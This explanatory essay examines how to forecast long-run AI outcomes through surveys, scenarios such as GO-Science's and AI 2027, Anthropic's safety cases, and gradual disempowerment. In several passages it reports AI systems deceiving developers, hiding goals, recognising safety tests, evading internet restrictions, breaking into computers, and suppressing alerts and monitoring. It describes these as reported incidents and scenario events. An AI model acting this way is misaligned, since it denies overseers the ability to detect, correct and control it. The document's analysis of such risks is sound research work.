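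That question was whether ARC Evals, now called METR, would find before 2030 that AI systems can operate and survive on their own. One criterion was that a system could resist attempts to shut it down outside a controlled environment. A reader of the summary asked whether it would be enough for a system to copy itself across several commercial cloud services, or whether it would have to break into secure computing clusters. Breaking into secure clusters is much harder, so two forecasters who read the criterion differently could give different probabilities even if they had the same expectations about AI.

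Another informative question for both groups was whether people they respected would become more or less worried by 2030. Watching trusted colleagues is a sensible way to catch evidence that nobody thought to list, but it works only if some of them examine the evidence for themselves.

### Where the two sides came closer

The groups' forecasts were much closer for a longer period and a wider range of disasters. They estimated the chance that, within a thousand years, AI will cause extinction, halve the world's population, or push average well-being below 4 out of 10. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%.

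In that comparison, the deadline moved from 2100 to about 3023, and the outcomes expanded to include disasters that humanity could survive. We therefore can't tell from the medians how much each change contributed to the agreement. But the medians suggest that many sceptics who doubt that AI will destroy humanity this century still don't believe it will turn out well. Several thought their own figures were worryingly high, and one saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% chance and a 25% chance of mass death.

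The groups also started from different views of the world. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species, humans, had often led to the extinction of others, such as large mammals on most continents. No event due by 2030 is likely to settle which view fits AI better. But evidence could gradually accumulate on some of their narrower disagreements, including how soon AI will far surpass humans and how well society will respond.

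### What has happened since the surveys

Events in 2025 and 2026 have moved at least three of the higher-ranked questions towards "yes".

The first question is whether deep-learning revenue will keep doubling every two years until 2030. According to Epoch AI's review of forecasts for 2025, the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI rose more than sixfold. But the question covers the whole industry and relies on figures from market research firms, so the revenue of three companies can't settle it. One slow period before 2030 would also produce a "no".

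The answer to the question about deceptive AI is probably already "yes", if we read the question literally. Under the final wording, it is enough for a leading laboratory to report publicly that one of its state-of-the-art systems behaved deceptively, and laboratories have reported deceptive behaviour in safety tests of their own models. But deception in a safety test is much weaker evidence than the incident an expert had imagined, in which a deployed system did something harmful that turned out not to be a mistake.

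The power-seeking question is harder to judge. It requires developers to try to disable or destroy a system that cost at least $5 million after it does something like hacking or evading their controls. In 2026, developers disclosed that AI agents had broken into outside organisations' computers during security tests, and one developer stopped a training run after an agent got around its internet restrictions. Both behaviours are on the question's list, but it is less clear that stopping a training run counts as trying to disable the system, particularly if the developer later resumes training with better safeguards.

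A forecaster can do better by estimating a new likelihood ratio for each of these events than by applying the survey's risk multiples. Participants gave one conditional forecast for power-seeking at any time before 2050, which had to cover both a minor incident in 2026 and a serious one in 2049. Someone who pictured the serious incident should update less on the minor one, although its early date might itself be a reason for concern.

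Other high-ranking questions are still open, including whether AI will unintentionally kill a million people. News alone can't resolve the pathogen question "yes", because someone must first assemble a panel of virologists and synthetic biologists and ask for their views.

### Good and mixed outcomes still lack indicators

Both studies started from a catastrophe and worked backwards, so an event with a low VOI for extinction could still be informative about how well people will live if they survive. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary broadly shared the concerned group's views but thought extinction about five times less likely than an extremely bad outcome of some kind. An indicator of extinction alone would miss most of the danger that reader saw.

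The same measure works with more than two outcomes. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that governments will agree on a way to share the wealth that AI creates.

| Long-run outcome | Now | If they agree | If they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| Mixed | 30% | 25% | 35% |
| Bad, but humanity survives | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The agreement has no value for forecasting extinction, because her estimate is 5% in every column. An interviewer who asked only about extinction would therefore have no reason to record it. For the full set of outcomes, however, the agreement has about 2% of the maximum value.

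To find real indicators of this kind, researchers would have to repeat the interviews with a different final question, such as whether most people in 2080 will live free of poverty under institutions that can still shut down the most powerful AI systems. They would also have to ask equally for encouraging and alarming events, whereas the interviewers in *Conditional Trees* usually asked only for events that would raise the risk. Written scenarios can suggest candidates because they describe the events leading to a particular future, but forecasters would still have to estimate how likely each event is in the other futures.

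## How are developments checked against written scenarios?

A scenario is a written, internally consistent account of one possible future. Some organisations write several contrasting scenarios and track which features of each are appearing in the world. Other forecasters write a single scenario with dates and grade its predictions as the dates pass. Both methods can show how fast AI is advancing and how widely people are using it. They help much less with judging the long-run outcome, because scenarios tend either to end before it or to split into different outcomes only after nearly all the events anyone can check.

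### Five futures for 2030

The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote its first set of AI scenarios in 2023, consulting over 70 experts. It began by choosing five "critical uncertainties", factors that are highly important to the future of AI and hard to predict. For each one, it described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gives 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations.

The team then tested every result against every other and threw out the combinations that made no sense. That left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. They weren't voting for the most likely futures, and the other eight combinations had passed the same coherence test, so it would be a mistake to give each of the five scenarios a 20% chance.

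GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates the set. It separates labour displacement from adoption, because people could use AI widely without losing their jobs to it. That makes six uncertainties, each now with an axis from 1 to 5.

| Axis | Meaning of 1 | Meaning of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI automates many digital tasks but struggles with long, open-ended ones | AI outperforms experts at nearly all mental work |
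| Distribution | A few companies and countries monopolise the best AI | Many compete, and everyone can afford access |
| Security | AI often evades human control, and misuse is severe and widespread | AI acts as intended, and misuse is rarer and milder |
| Adoption | People use AI regularly, but mostly for certain tasks and with little autonomy | AI runs throughout the economy with wide autonomy |
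| Labour displacement | AI mainly helps workers | AI mainly replaces workers |
| Global cooperation | Rivalry leads to fragmentation and conflict | Countries still compete but agree on shared standards |

The ends of the axes are relative to what could plausibly happen by 2030. A capability score of 1 still means AI that is much better than in 2026, and a security score of 5 still allows some malicious use.

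| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, progress stalls and AI disrupts less than people expected. In Open Frontier, the technology is similar, but models that anyone can download nearly match the best ones, which spreads both economic opportunity and cyberattacks. In Augmented Growth, the economy booms while humans still supervise most tasks. In Transformation Economy, AI is as capable as in Augmented Growth, but it replaces many office workers and most of the profits leave the UK. In Take-Off, AI surpasses experts at almost everything, hides its goals and controls critical systems.

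A high score isn't always good, so adding up a row would be meaningless. Transformation Economy and Take-Off both total 18, but AI is mostly under control in the first and secretly resists control in the second.

Most of the scenarios would also be hard to label good or bad. In Take-Off, decades of scientific progress happen in a few years, and the economy grows as fast as it did after the Second World War. Augmented Growth looks much safer in 2030, but GO-Science warns that dangerous systems could still spread afterwards because nobody can reliably enforce safety standards worldwide. All five scenarios have only a short outlook to 2040, so they describe a stage on the way to a long-run outcome.

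### Placing a development on the axes

GO-Science gives no probabilities for its five scenarios. It expects the real future to contain elements of all of them, and perhaps to shift from one to another. A development can therefore have a position on the six axes without belonging to a single scenario.

The break-ins by AI agents during security tests in 2026 show how this works. GO-Science doesn't score individual events, so these scores are only one possible reading.

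| Axis | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Anything from 1 to 5 | AI outperforms human experts at cybersecurity even in the scenarios that score 1 |
| Distribution | None | The break-ins don't show how many companies can build such systems |
| Security | 2 | The agents did things nobody intended, but a score of 1 requires severe and widespread harm |
| Adoption | None | The agents were in tests, not in ordinary use |
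| Labour displacement | None | Nobody lost a job to them |
| Global cooperation | None yet | It depends on how governments respond |

The break-in has a clear score on only one axis, a 2 for security. That matches Open Frontier and is close to Take-Off, but it doesn't show that the world is heading towards either, because the scores in the scenarios describe 2030. The same break-in could come before the safest of the five futures or the most dangerous one. Augmented Growth reaches a 5 for security because dangerous incidents before 2030 frightened people into making AI safer. Take-Off also has incidents, but they look isolated and the repairs seem to work.

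To update a forecast, the analyst would have to estimate how likely such a break-in is on the way to each future. GO-Science deliberately leaves out these estimates because it distinguishes risk from deep uncertainty, which it believes nobody can resolve by collecting more data or calculating probabilities. This is reasonable for testing whether a policy would work in very different conditions, but the analyst can't tell from the scenarios alone how far any piece of news should move a forecast.

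Suppose an analyst scores many developments and arrives at 3, 2, 3, 4, 3 and 2, in the order of the table. The differences from Transformation Economy add up to 5, those from Slow Burn to 10, and those from each of the other three scenarios to 7. Transformation Economy is the closest, but it matches the analyst's scores exactly only on capability. The sum also gives security and distribution equal weight, which few people worried about catastrophe would accept.

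Some futures don't resemble any of the profiles. GO-Science generally assumes that more capable AI leads to more adoption, but admits that laws, costs or public opposition could keep very capable AI from being used much. The scenarios also leave out any new action by the UK government, so that departments can test different policies against the same background. If Parliament passed a major AI law in 2027, events could stop matching any of the five scenarios.

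### Scenarios with more than one ending

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, built its five scenarios mainly around whether automated research makes AI improve quickly or progress levels off, and whether one dominant actor or many competitors control the most advanced systems. CFG's *The future of AI* gives each scenario two endings.

In its first scenario, Plateau, AI runs into technical limits and investors lose interest. Early in 2027, a leading company makes one last attempt with a huge training run. If the system disappoints, the result is a "bright winter" in which cheap, useful AI spreads slowly and society has time to adapt. If it works, a rival releases a similar model that anyone can download, hackers remove its safeguards, and a wave of cyberattacks follows. The better ending comes from the technical failure, so someone who treated every advance in AI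 as good news would revise their forecast in the wrong direction.

Because CFG includes dates, readers can also check the early events. In Plateau, capabilities have levelled off by late 2026 amid an investment drought. GO-Science reports that spending by the largest technology companies more than doubled between 2023 and 2025. It also cites METR, which tests how well AI systems work on their own. METR found that by February 2026 AI could succeed about half the time on software tasks that take people 12 hours. This evidence counts against Plateau's timing, though progress could still level off later.

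### Attaching questions to a scenario

GO-Science tells officials to ask how they would know that the world was moving towards one of its scenarios, and what they would need to measure, but leaves them to find the answers. Two proposals from 2020 suggest how they could do so.

Peter Scoblic, a national security scholar, and Philip Tetlock proposed writing clusters of forecasting questions for each scenario, because a single question is usually too narrow to show which future is coming. Forecasters give probabilities for events in the next year or two, and planners watch which scenario's events are becoming more likely.

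For example, an official might want to distinguish between two scenarios with equally capable AI, Transformation Economy and Augmented Growth. The events and probabilities in this table are invented.

| Event by 2028 | If heading for Transformation Economy | If heading for Augmented Growth | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies hold most of the market for leading AI | 70% | 20% | 3.5 |
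| Entry-level hiring in office jobs falls by a quarter | 80% | 40% | 2 |
| Allied countries have no shared safety standards | 80% | 30% | 2.7 |

If all three events happen and are independent, the evidence favours Transformation Economy by a factor of about 19. If the first two happen but the allies do agree on standards, the third ratio becomes 20/70, and the combined ratio is only 2. Real events like these would not be independent, since a market with two dominant companies might make agreement harder, so both figures are probably too high.

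The comparison also covers only two scenarios, and all three events would be fairly likely on the way to a third, Take-Off. An official who left out Take-Off could become very confident in Transformation Economy without noticing that the same evidence fits a much more dangerous future. The table therefore needs a column for every scenario she considers possible.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, proposed a similar method in *Future Indices*. Analysts start from a broad question, such as whether tension between the United States and China will grow. They break it into factors that would drive the answer, find something measurable for each factor, and ask a crowd to forecast the measurements. They then combine the forecasts into an index.

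One way to build such an index is to compare each forecast with the past trend. Imagine that the crowd expects trade restrictions to be 1 standard deviation above trend, military incidents 0.5 above and visa refusals 0.2 below. If experts give these measures weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, the index is

(0.5 × 1) + (0.3 × 0.5) − (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.61

which means that tension is likely to grow faster than before. Forecasters can update the index long before anyone knows the answer to the broad question. But 0.61 isn't a probability, and different weights would change it.

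Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, have also combined scenarios with forecasting in a project called AI Pathways.

### AI 2027 as a dated story

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, describes almost month by month what might happen in AI. It centres on OpenBrain, a fictional American company.

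In the story, OpenBrain automates programming early in 2027 and uses its AI systems to speed up its research. China steals the company's best model. As the systems improve, they develop goals that conflict with their developers' and begin to plot against them. Researchers discover that the leading system has been lying about its work on interpretability (the study of what happens inside an AI model), probably because that work could expose it. The news leaks, and a small group of executives and officials has to choose between slowing down and continuing to race.

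If they race on, the AI persuades the government to use it everywhere, including in the military. It helps build a large robot workforce, then kills all humans with a biological weapon. If they slow down, outside researchers help build systems whose reasoning people can monitor. These systems make breakthroughs in safety, which lead to a superintelligence that obeys a committee of company leaders and officials. The committee happens to use its power mostly well, and rapid growth and prosperity follow.

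The first ending is an existential catastrophe on any definition. The second is harder to classify, because a few people control humanity's future. Someone who thinks self-government is essential to a good outcome could reasonably call it bad or mixed.

According to *AI 2027*, its writers started in the present and repeatedly asked what would happen next until they reached an ending. They scrapped the whole story and began again many times. They wrote the race ending first, then added a second branch, which they found harder because they had to reach a good outcome from a difficult situation. The race ending came more naturally to them, but that isn't independent evidence that it is more likely.

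A detailed story is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If it makes 20 independent claims and each is 90% likely, there is only a 12% chance that all of them are true. In an interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that specific ones are still valuable because they make people think through the details. He and his colleagues wanted their story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail.

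Kokotajlo had written an earlier scenario in 2021, covering the years up to 2026. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander judges that Kokotajlo got most of it right, though Alexander helped write the new scenario and so wasn't a neutral judge. He lists three misses. American restrictions on chip exports to China and an AI victory over people at the board game Diplomacy both happened sooner than Kokotajlo expected, and the rise in AI-generated propaganda he predicted didn't happen.

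### How the authors graded 2025

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) compared the first months of the AI 2027 scenario with what had happened. They gave each numerical prediction a "pace". If the scenario allowed six months for a change that actually took eight, the pace is 6/8, or 75%. A pace of 100% means events are exactly on schedule.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
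|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion by October 2025 |
| Growth in computing power | Rapid | Mostly on pace, except perhaps for the largest training run |
| Speed-up of AI software research from using AI | Already noticeable in early 2025 | Well behind pace |

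Lifland and Kokotajlo concluded that AI overall was advancing at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, but that number depends heavily on how they combined the results for 15 predictions. Seven of the predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The average of all 15 is 75%, and the median is 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought that counting every prediction equally gave computing power too much influence, so they first combined the predictions within each category and then combined the categories. The results ranged from 58% to 66%.

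If all seven computing predictions had been exactly on pace, the other eight would have needed to average only 53% for the overall average to reach 75%. Grouping by category is therefore sensible, since computing power matters mainly for what it allows AI to do. Grouping also makes the headline figure depend on how the graders define the categories.

A reader of Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading gave an example of how a few accurate numbers can mislead. Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson, who had built models of when advanced AI would arrive, predicted fairly accurately how much companies would spend on computing and how much computation a dollar would buy. But algorithms improved by about 200% a year, not the 30% Cotra had assumed. That error and a few smaller ones in the same direction were enough to make the whole estimate wrong.

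Some of the individual grades are also hard to interpret. One measure is the length, in human working time, of programming tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. Progress on it was 104% of the pace in a central path from the model behind the scenario, but only 66% of the pace in the graph that readers originally saw, because the graph contained an error.

The graders scored the speed-up of AI research at just 17%. In a reply on the newsletter Second Thoughts, one of them explained that this was mostly because they had revised their estimate of the starting point. They wrote *AI 2027* before METR published a trial in which programmers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools. Suppose *AI 2027* assumed that AI made research 1.3 times as fast in early 2025, but the true figure was 1.1 and rose to 1.3 by the end of the year. There would have been no progress measured from the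 original estimate, but quite a lot measured from the true starting point.

Most of the predictions without numbers did well. As predicted, companies advertised AI agents as personal assistants but few people used them, while specialised agents began to change how programmers worked. But the race between companies was closer than in *AI 2027*, which put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated the real lead at no more than two months. They admitted that some of their correct statements, such as those about how companies train models to follow written rules, were already true when they published.

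### From pace to dates

The authors use the pace to adjust their forecast of when later events in the story will happen. *AI 2027* reaches superintelligence at the end of 2027, about 32 months after publication. Dividing 32 by the pace gives the adjusted number of months from publication to superintelligence.

| Pace | Months from April 2025 | Superintelligence arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 32 | December 2027 |
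| 90% | 36 | April 2028 |
| 75% | 43 | November 2028 |
| 65% | 49 | May 2029 |

This simple method assumes a constant pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in computing power and in the number of human researchers to slow, so in February they moved the corresponding date from mid-2029 to mid-2030.

In July 2026 the authors raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%, and in August they gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. Some of the rise may be because the later figures don't cover the same predictions as the earlier 65%. The August grading leaves out the predictions for benchmarks in mid-2025, which had included the disappointing SWE-bench score, but it also leaves out those for computing power in late 2025, so the overall effect isn't obvious.

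The August grading also found a bigger departure from the story. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese government has merged the country's AI projects and made computing power a high priority by mid-2026, but the authors saw no sign of such a merger. Their largest numerical error was about how much the public cares about AI, although they doubted that the survey they had chosen measured this well. The AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind the scenario, had published no newer grading by early October 2026.

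In all these cases, people graded their own work. It helps that they publish their reasoning and admit errors, but they also chose the measures, the categories and how to treat unclear cases. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) instead gives a verdict on each major prediction in another forecast of AGI by 2027. Three were on track, one was clearly wrong, two were open and two were too early to judge. The scorecard also states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict. That makes it harder to reinterpret a prediction later, though a verdict is less informative than an estimate of the pace of progress.

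### A rival forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor published a different forecast, *AI as Normal Technology*, in the same month as *AI 2027*. They expect AI to matter about as much as electricity or the internet, but to change society gradually. They think the pace will depend mainly on how quickly organisations can adopt AI and make it reliable, however capable the systems become. They expect people to remain better than the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years.

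AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor mainly on three claims: that advanced AI would spread slowly once it exists, that there are strict limits on how fast AI can improve, and that people could keep advanced systems safe by controlling them without first giving them the right goals. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the first two, society should have decades to deal with most problems, but if they are wrong, the slow adoption of past technologies is a poor guide to AI.

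In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published by the magazine Asterisk in November 2025, proponents of the view that AI is a normal technology accept that their view will have failed, or stopped being useful, if "strong AGI" is developed and deployed within a decade. By "strong AGI" they mean AI that can do virtually everything people can, but faster and more cheaply. They also think they are more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself recursively, with each generation building a better one.

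According to a contributor to the forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked without special preparation in 2025 or 2026. Such an assistant would be strong evidence against his view, but the lack of one in 2025 was weak evidence for it, because *AI 2027* had also predicted that personal assistants would struggle that year.

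The joint statement shows how widely this problem applies. It grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where people from both sides looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and found none. Both sides thought AI might outscore human experts by 2027 or 2028 on all the benchmarks that leading companies reported at the time. They also said they wouldn't be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight by the end of 2029. They all expected strong AGI to arrive in 2029 or later, while in the scenario it arrives in 2027.

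The *AI 2027* team agreed only to a limited extent, because the scenario moved faster than their own median estimates. In November 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Thomas Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035.

If one side thinks it is 90% likely that AI will master the benchmarks by 2028 and the other thinks it is 80% likely, AI mastering them by then would favour the first side by a likelihood ratio of only 9/8. It would confirm that AI had become more capable, which neither side doubted, but they disagree about how well benchmark scores translate into useful work. Epoch AI similarly points out that a forecaster may expect human-level AI to arrive late because they expect benchmark scores to rise slowly, or because they think the scores are a poor measure of progress towards it.

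A high pace is therefore better evidence for *AI 2027* if it comes from measures on which the two sides disagree. Rapid revenue growth is some evidence, since it suggests that people find AI useful, but a popular product can earn a lot without replacing many workers. A sustained acceleration in research would be much stronger evidence if it happened because AI was doing most of the research. The joint statement calls for better measures of this kind and describes a shared effort to develop them.

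They may also disagree about whether the decisive event has occurred. Narayanan and Kapoor see AGI as a property of a system together with its environment, and they don't think anyone can build it in a laboratory alone. If a company announced AGI but most workplaces carried on as before, Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the company's test results and still deny that their forecast had failed.

### Why the pace doesn't reveal the ending

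The race and slowdown endings of *AI 2027* share the same story up to the branch, so events that match it are equally likely under both, giving a likelihood ratio of 1. Someone who considered the endings equally likely in April 2025 should still consider them equally likely after a perfect match up to that point. This holds whether the pace is 65% or 90%, and however many predictions came true.

That ratio compares only the two endings with each other. The evidence can still change the overall chance of catastrophe by making a fast future more likely than a slow one. LEAP's median experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. Suppose a forecaster who accepts those figures gives rapid progress a 25% chance, and the match with *AI 2027* is three times as likely if progress is rapid as if it is slow. Her probability of rapid progress rises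 to 50%, and her overall probability of catastrophe rises from 4% to 6%. Even if evidence about speed made her certain of rapid progress, her probability of catastrophe would rise only to 10%.

The pace could also affect the outcome directly. At 75% of the scenario's speed, superintelligence would arrive almost a year later than in the story, giving governments more time to pass laws and researchers more time to study the systems. Changing only the dates and keeping the same plot would miss these effects. The later the branch comes, the more the people who face it may differ from the executives and officials in *AI 2027*.

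The grades also can't show whether the more alarming parts of the shared story are coming true. A reader of Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading pointed out that they can measure benchmark scores and revenue much more rigorously than whether a model has the goals its developers intended. A model that hides unintended goals may pass the same tests as one with the intended goals. Even clear proof of hidden goals wouldn't favour the race ending over the slowdown ending, since both begin with a system deceiving its developers.

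The two endings first differ in how people respond to that discovery. In the story this happens late in 2027, a few months before superintelligence arrives. At 75% of the scenario's pace it would happen in the second half of 2028, still only a few months before superintelligence.

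## Can good and bad outcomes be told apart early?

Good and bad outcomes can only partly be told apart early, because many of the same events would happen on the way to either. A model that passes its safety tests may be safe, or it may be hiding its goals. A serious incident may be the first of many, or it may frighten people into preventing more.

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a bad long-run outcome at 20%. She sees an event that was 55% likely if the outcome will be bad and 50% likely otherwise, a likelihood ratio of 1.1. This raises her odds of a bad outcome from 0.25 to 0.275, so her forecast rises only to about 21.6%. If the event had not happened, her forecast would have fallen to about 18.4%.

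Fifteen independent events like this, all pointing the same way, would raise her probability of a bad outcome to 51%. But she shouldn't expect such a run, because each event has close to a 50% chance of happening whether the outcome will be good or bad. She would typically need to observe about 600 cases to reach a combined likelihood ratio of 20 in favour of the truth. A small error in her estimates could also move her probability in the wrong direction. If the event was really 48% likely on the way to a bad outcome, and not 55%, it should have slightly lowered her probability of one.

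### Anthropic's three cases

The AI company Anthropic faced the problem of telling good and bad outcomes apart early when it explained its research plans. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides possible futures into three cases by how hard it is to make advanced AI safe.

- Optimistic: techniques that already existed in 2023, such as training models on human feedback, are largely sufficient. There is very little chance that a safety failure causes a catastrophe.
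- Intermediate: a catastrophe is possible or even plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it.
- Pessimistic: nobody can control a system that is much more capable than humans, so nobody should build one.

These cases describe how difficult alignment is, which isn't the same as the long-run outcome. Even in the optimistic case, people could misuse AI, or it could upset the balance of power between countries. In the pessimistic case, humanity could still do well if people discovered the problem in time and stopped.

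Anthropic planned to find out which case holds by developing safety techniques and better ways of measuring whether they work. Repeated failure of these techniques would be an important sign of the pessimistic case. Anthropic expected that, if its training methods went well, its models would pass even very hard tests, including "honeypots" that tempt a model to misbehave. But it acknowledged that such results could mean either a very optimistic situation or one of the most pessimistic, because a model that was only pretending to be aligned would also pass.

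The table uses invented numbers to show what happens to a forecaster's beliefs when a new model takes a hard test.

| Case | Before the test | Chance that the model passes | If it passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is easy | 30% | 95% | 43% | 4% |
| Alignment is hard, but flaws are visible | 50% | 40% | 30% | 90% |
| Models only appear aligned | 20% | 90% | 27% | 6% |

A pass makes both the best case and the worst case more likely, while a failure points strongly to the middle case, in which developers can at least see what they have to fix. Treating every pass as good news and every failure as bad news would therefore often be wrong.

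Anthropic hoped that interpretability research would distinguish the best case from the worst by showing what a model is computing, regardless of how it behaves in a test. It thought telling them apart this way would be "merely very difficult", but "nearly impossible" with other approaches. It also warned that signs of a pessimistic case could be sudden and hard to spot. Anthropic said it should act as if that case might be true until there was enough evidence against it.

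### When a model recognises the test

In 2025, AI developers reported that some models could detect when they were taking a safety test. This makes a pass less informative, though it doesn't necessarily mean that the models were deceptive, since artificial situations are often easy to recognise.

Suppose an aligned model misbehaves in 2% of tests, while a misaligned model misbehaves in 2% of the tests it recognises as tests and 60% of the tests it doesn't.

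| Share of tests that the misaligned model recognises | How far a pass favours alignment | How far a failure favours misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.45 | 30 |
| Half | 1.42 | 15.5 |
| 90% | 1.06 | 3.9 |

In the last row, a pass is almost worthless, but a failure is still fairly strong evidence.

Developers have also found problems outside formal tests. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 and cited two of the company's own reports, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). In early October, OpenAI reported that AI agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. A month later, it reported that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. In response to the lawsuit, OpenAI's spokesperson said that every major AI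 laboratory had identified the same challenge.

These reports count against the optimistic case. If techniques from 2023 were largely sufficient, a leading developer would probably not be making them three years later. They are less useful for choosing between the other two cases. OpenAI caught the behaviour it described, which fits the intermediate case, but nobody can count the behaviour that developers missed.

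### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. This route to catastrophe might have no moment that exposes it, whereas a misaligned model's behavior might eventually reveal the problem.

Economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because people steer them, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't run without people. About 60% of US GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of GDP, so companies need human workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI could do these jobs better and more cheaply, institutions would lose much of their incentive to look after people.

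Kulveit and colleagues compare this with countries that rely on oil revenue. A government that gets its money from oil instead of taxes depends less on its citizens and can more easily ignore them.

Competition makes the process hard to stop. A company that waits for a human to approve every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that relies on human officials and soldiers may fall behind its rivals. Solving the problem in one area can also make it worse in another. For example, if AI took most people's jobs and the government taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income, citizens would depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

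### Why each step can look like progress

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may remain rich while their share of economic and political influence shrinks. The economy grows, crime falls and public services improve. People still vote, but politicians rely on AI to suggest laws, write them and explain what they mean. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet their basic needs in a wealthy economy.

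If relative disempowerment led to absolute disempowerment, a forecaster who judged the outcome by growth and public services would see mostly good news until late, much as she would if AI were simply making life better.

Individual users may also welcome the change. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyses 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude models for disempowerment potential, roughly the risk that users come away with beliefs or choices that aren't really their own. Severe cases made up fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but potentially disempowering conversations became more common over time, and users rated them more highly than others. User satisfaction is therefore a poor warning of this kind of harm.

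*Who's in Charge?* also suggests that people working with AI assistants will probably displace people working alone before AI agents displace both groups. If these teams' work was cheaper but reflected human values less well, people could lose influence while still holding the jobs.

### Measuring a slow loss

Kulveit and colleagues propose a range of indicators, but most of them could rise in a good future as well as a bad one.

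| Proposed indicator | Why a rise could be good | Why a rise could be bad |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of GDP, separate from labour and capital | AI makes people richer | People lose economic power |
| Share of major company decisions made mainly by AI | Companies make fewer mistakes | Nobody can explain or reverse the decisions |
| Share of popular content created mainly by AI | More people can make films and music | AI systems shape what people want |
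| Complexity of laws | Laws deal better with unusual cases | Citizens can't understand them |

If AI makes most major company decisions in 88% of bad futures and 80% of good ones, observing this favors a bad future by a likelihood ratio of only 1.1.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes a more detailed index of human influence over culture. It covers how much culture people produce, whether people with real authority oversee what reaches an audience, how much of their social time people spend with each other instead of with AI, and how varied AI-generated culture is. The formula for the last part is

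diversity = min(1, *S*_AI / *S*_base)

where *S*_AI is the variety of AI-generated culture and *S*_base is the variety of human culture in the same country or region. Both are entropies, which are higher when work is divided more evenly among more traditions. If people divide their work equally among eight traditions and AI systems divide theirs equally between two, the score is one third. But AI systems could get a perfect score by producing a huge variety of work that no human had influenced. Diversity can reveal one kind of cultural loss, but it doesn't show who is in charge.

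*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues more broadly that indicators of how widely people use AI don't necessarily show whether people have lost power. Programmers who let AI write all their code, for example, may be able to do much more than before. The post suggests asking people whether they feel in control, and testing whether they can predict what a system will do. Researchers could also check whether human overseers are only rubber-stamping the AI's choices by sending them some decisions that they ought to reject.

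That last test is promising because it measures whether oversight works, not just whether it exists. But it could miss some failures. One commenter on the post pointed out that overseers may recognise a problem but do nothing because they fear liability.

### Would everyone lose power?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, doubts that all of humanity would lose power if AI were aligned. People who earned no wages could still own companies, and aligned AI could invest their money for them. Governments could tax AI systems' earnings. The leaders of a few powerful countries and companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them, and would be few enough to agree on a response.

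The notes give a rough guess that universal disempowerment with aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either a small group gaining extreme power over everyone else or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. But most people would also lose their influence in a world run by a small elite, so this objection changes which bad outcome to expect more than whether to expect one.

Legal ownership also doesn't guarantee control. Britain's tax office still acts in the King's name, but he doesn't decide how the government spends the money. But English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, which were obvious at the time.

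According to the notes, it is also unclear whether handing decisions to AI is bad. If aligned AI were wiser and less selfish than human leaders, refusing its help could be a serious mistake. As with the imaginary world of 2080, the answer depends partly on whether self-government matters in itself, which more data can't settle.

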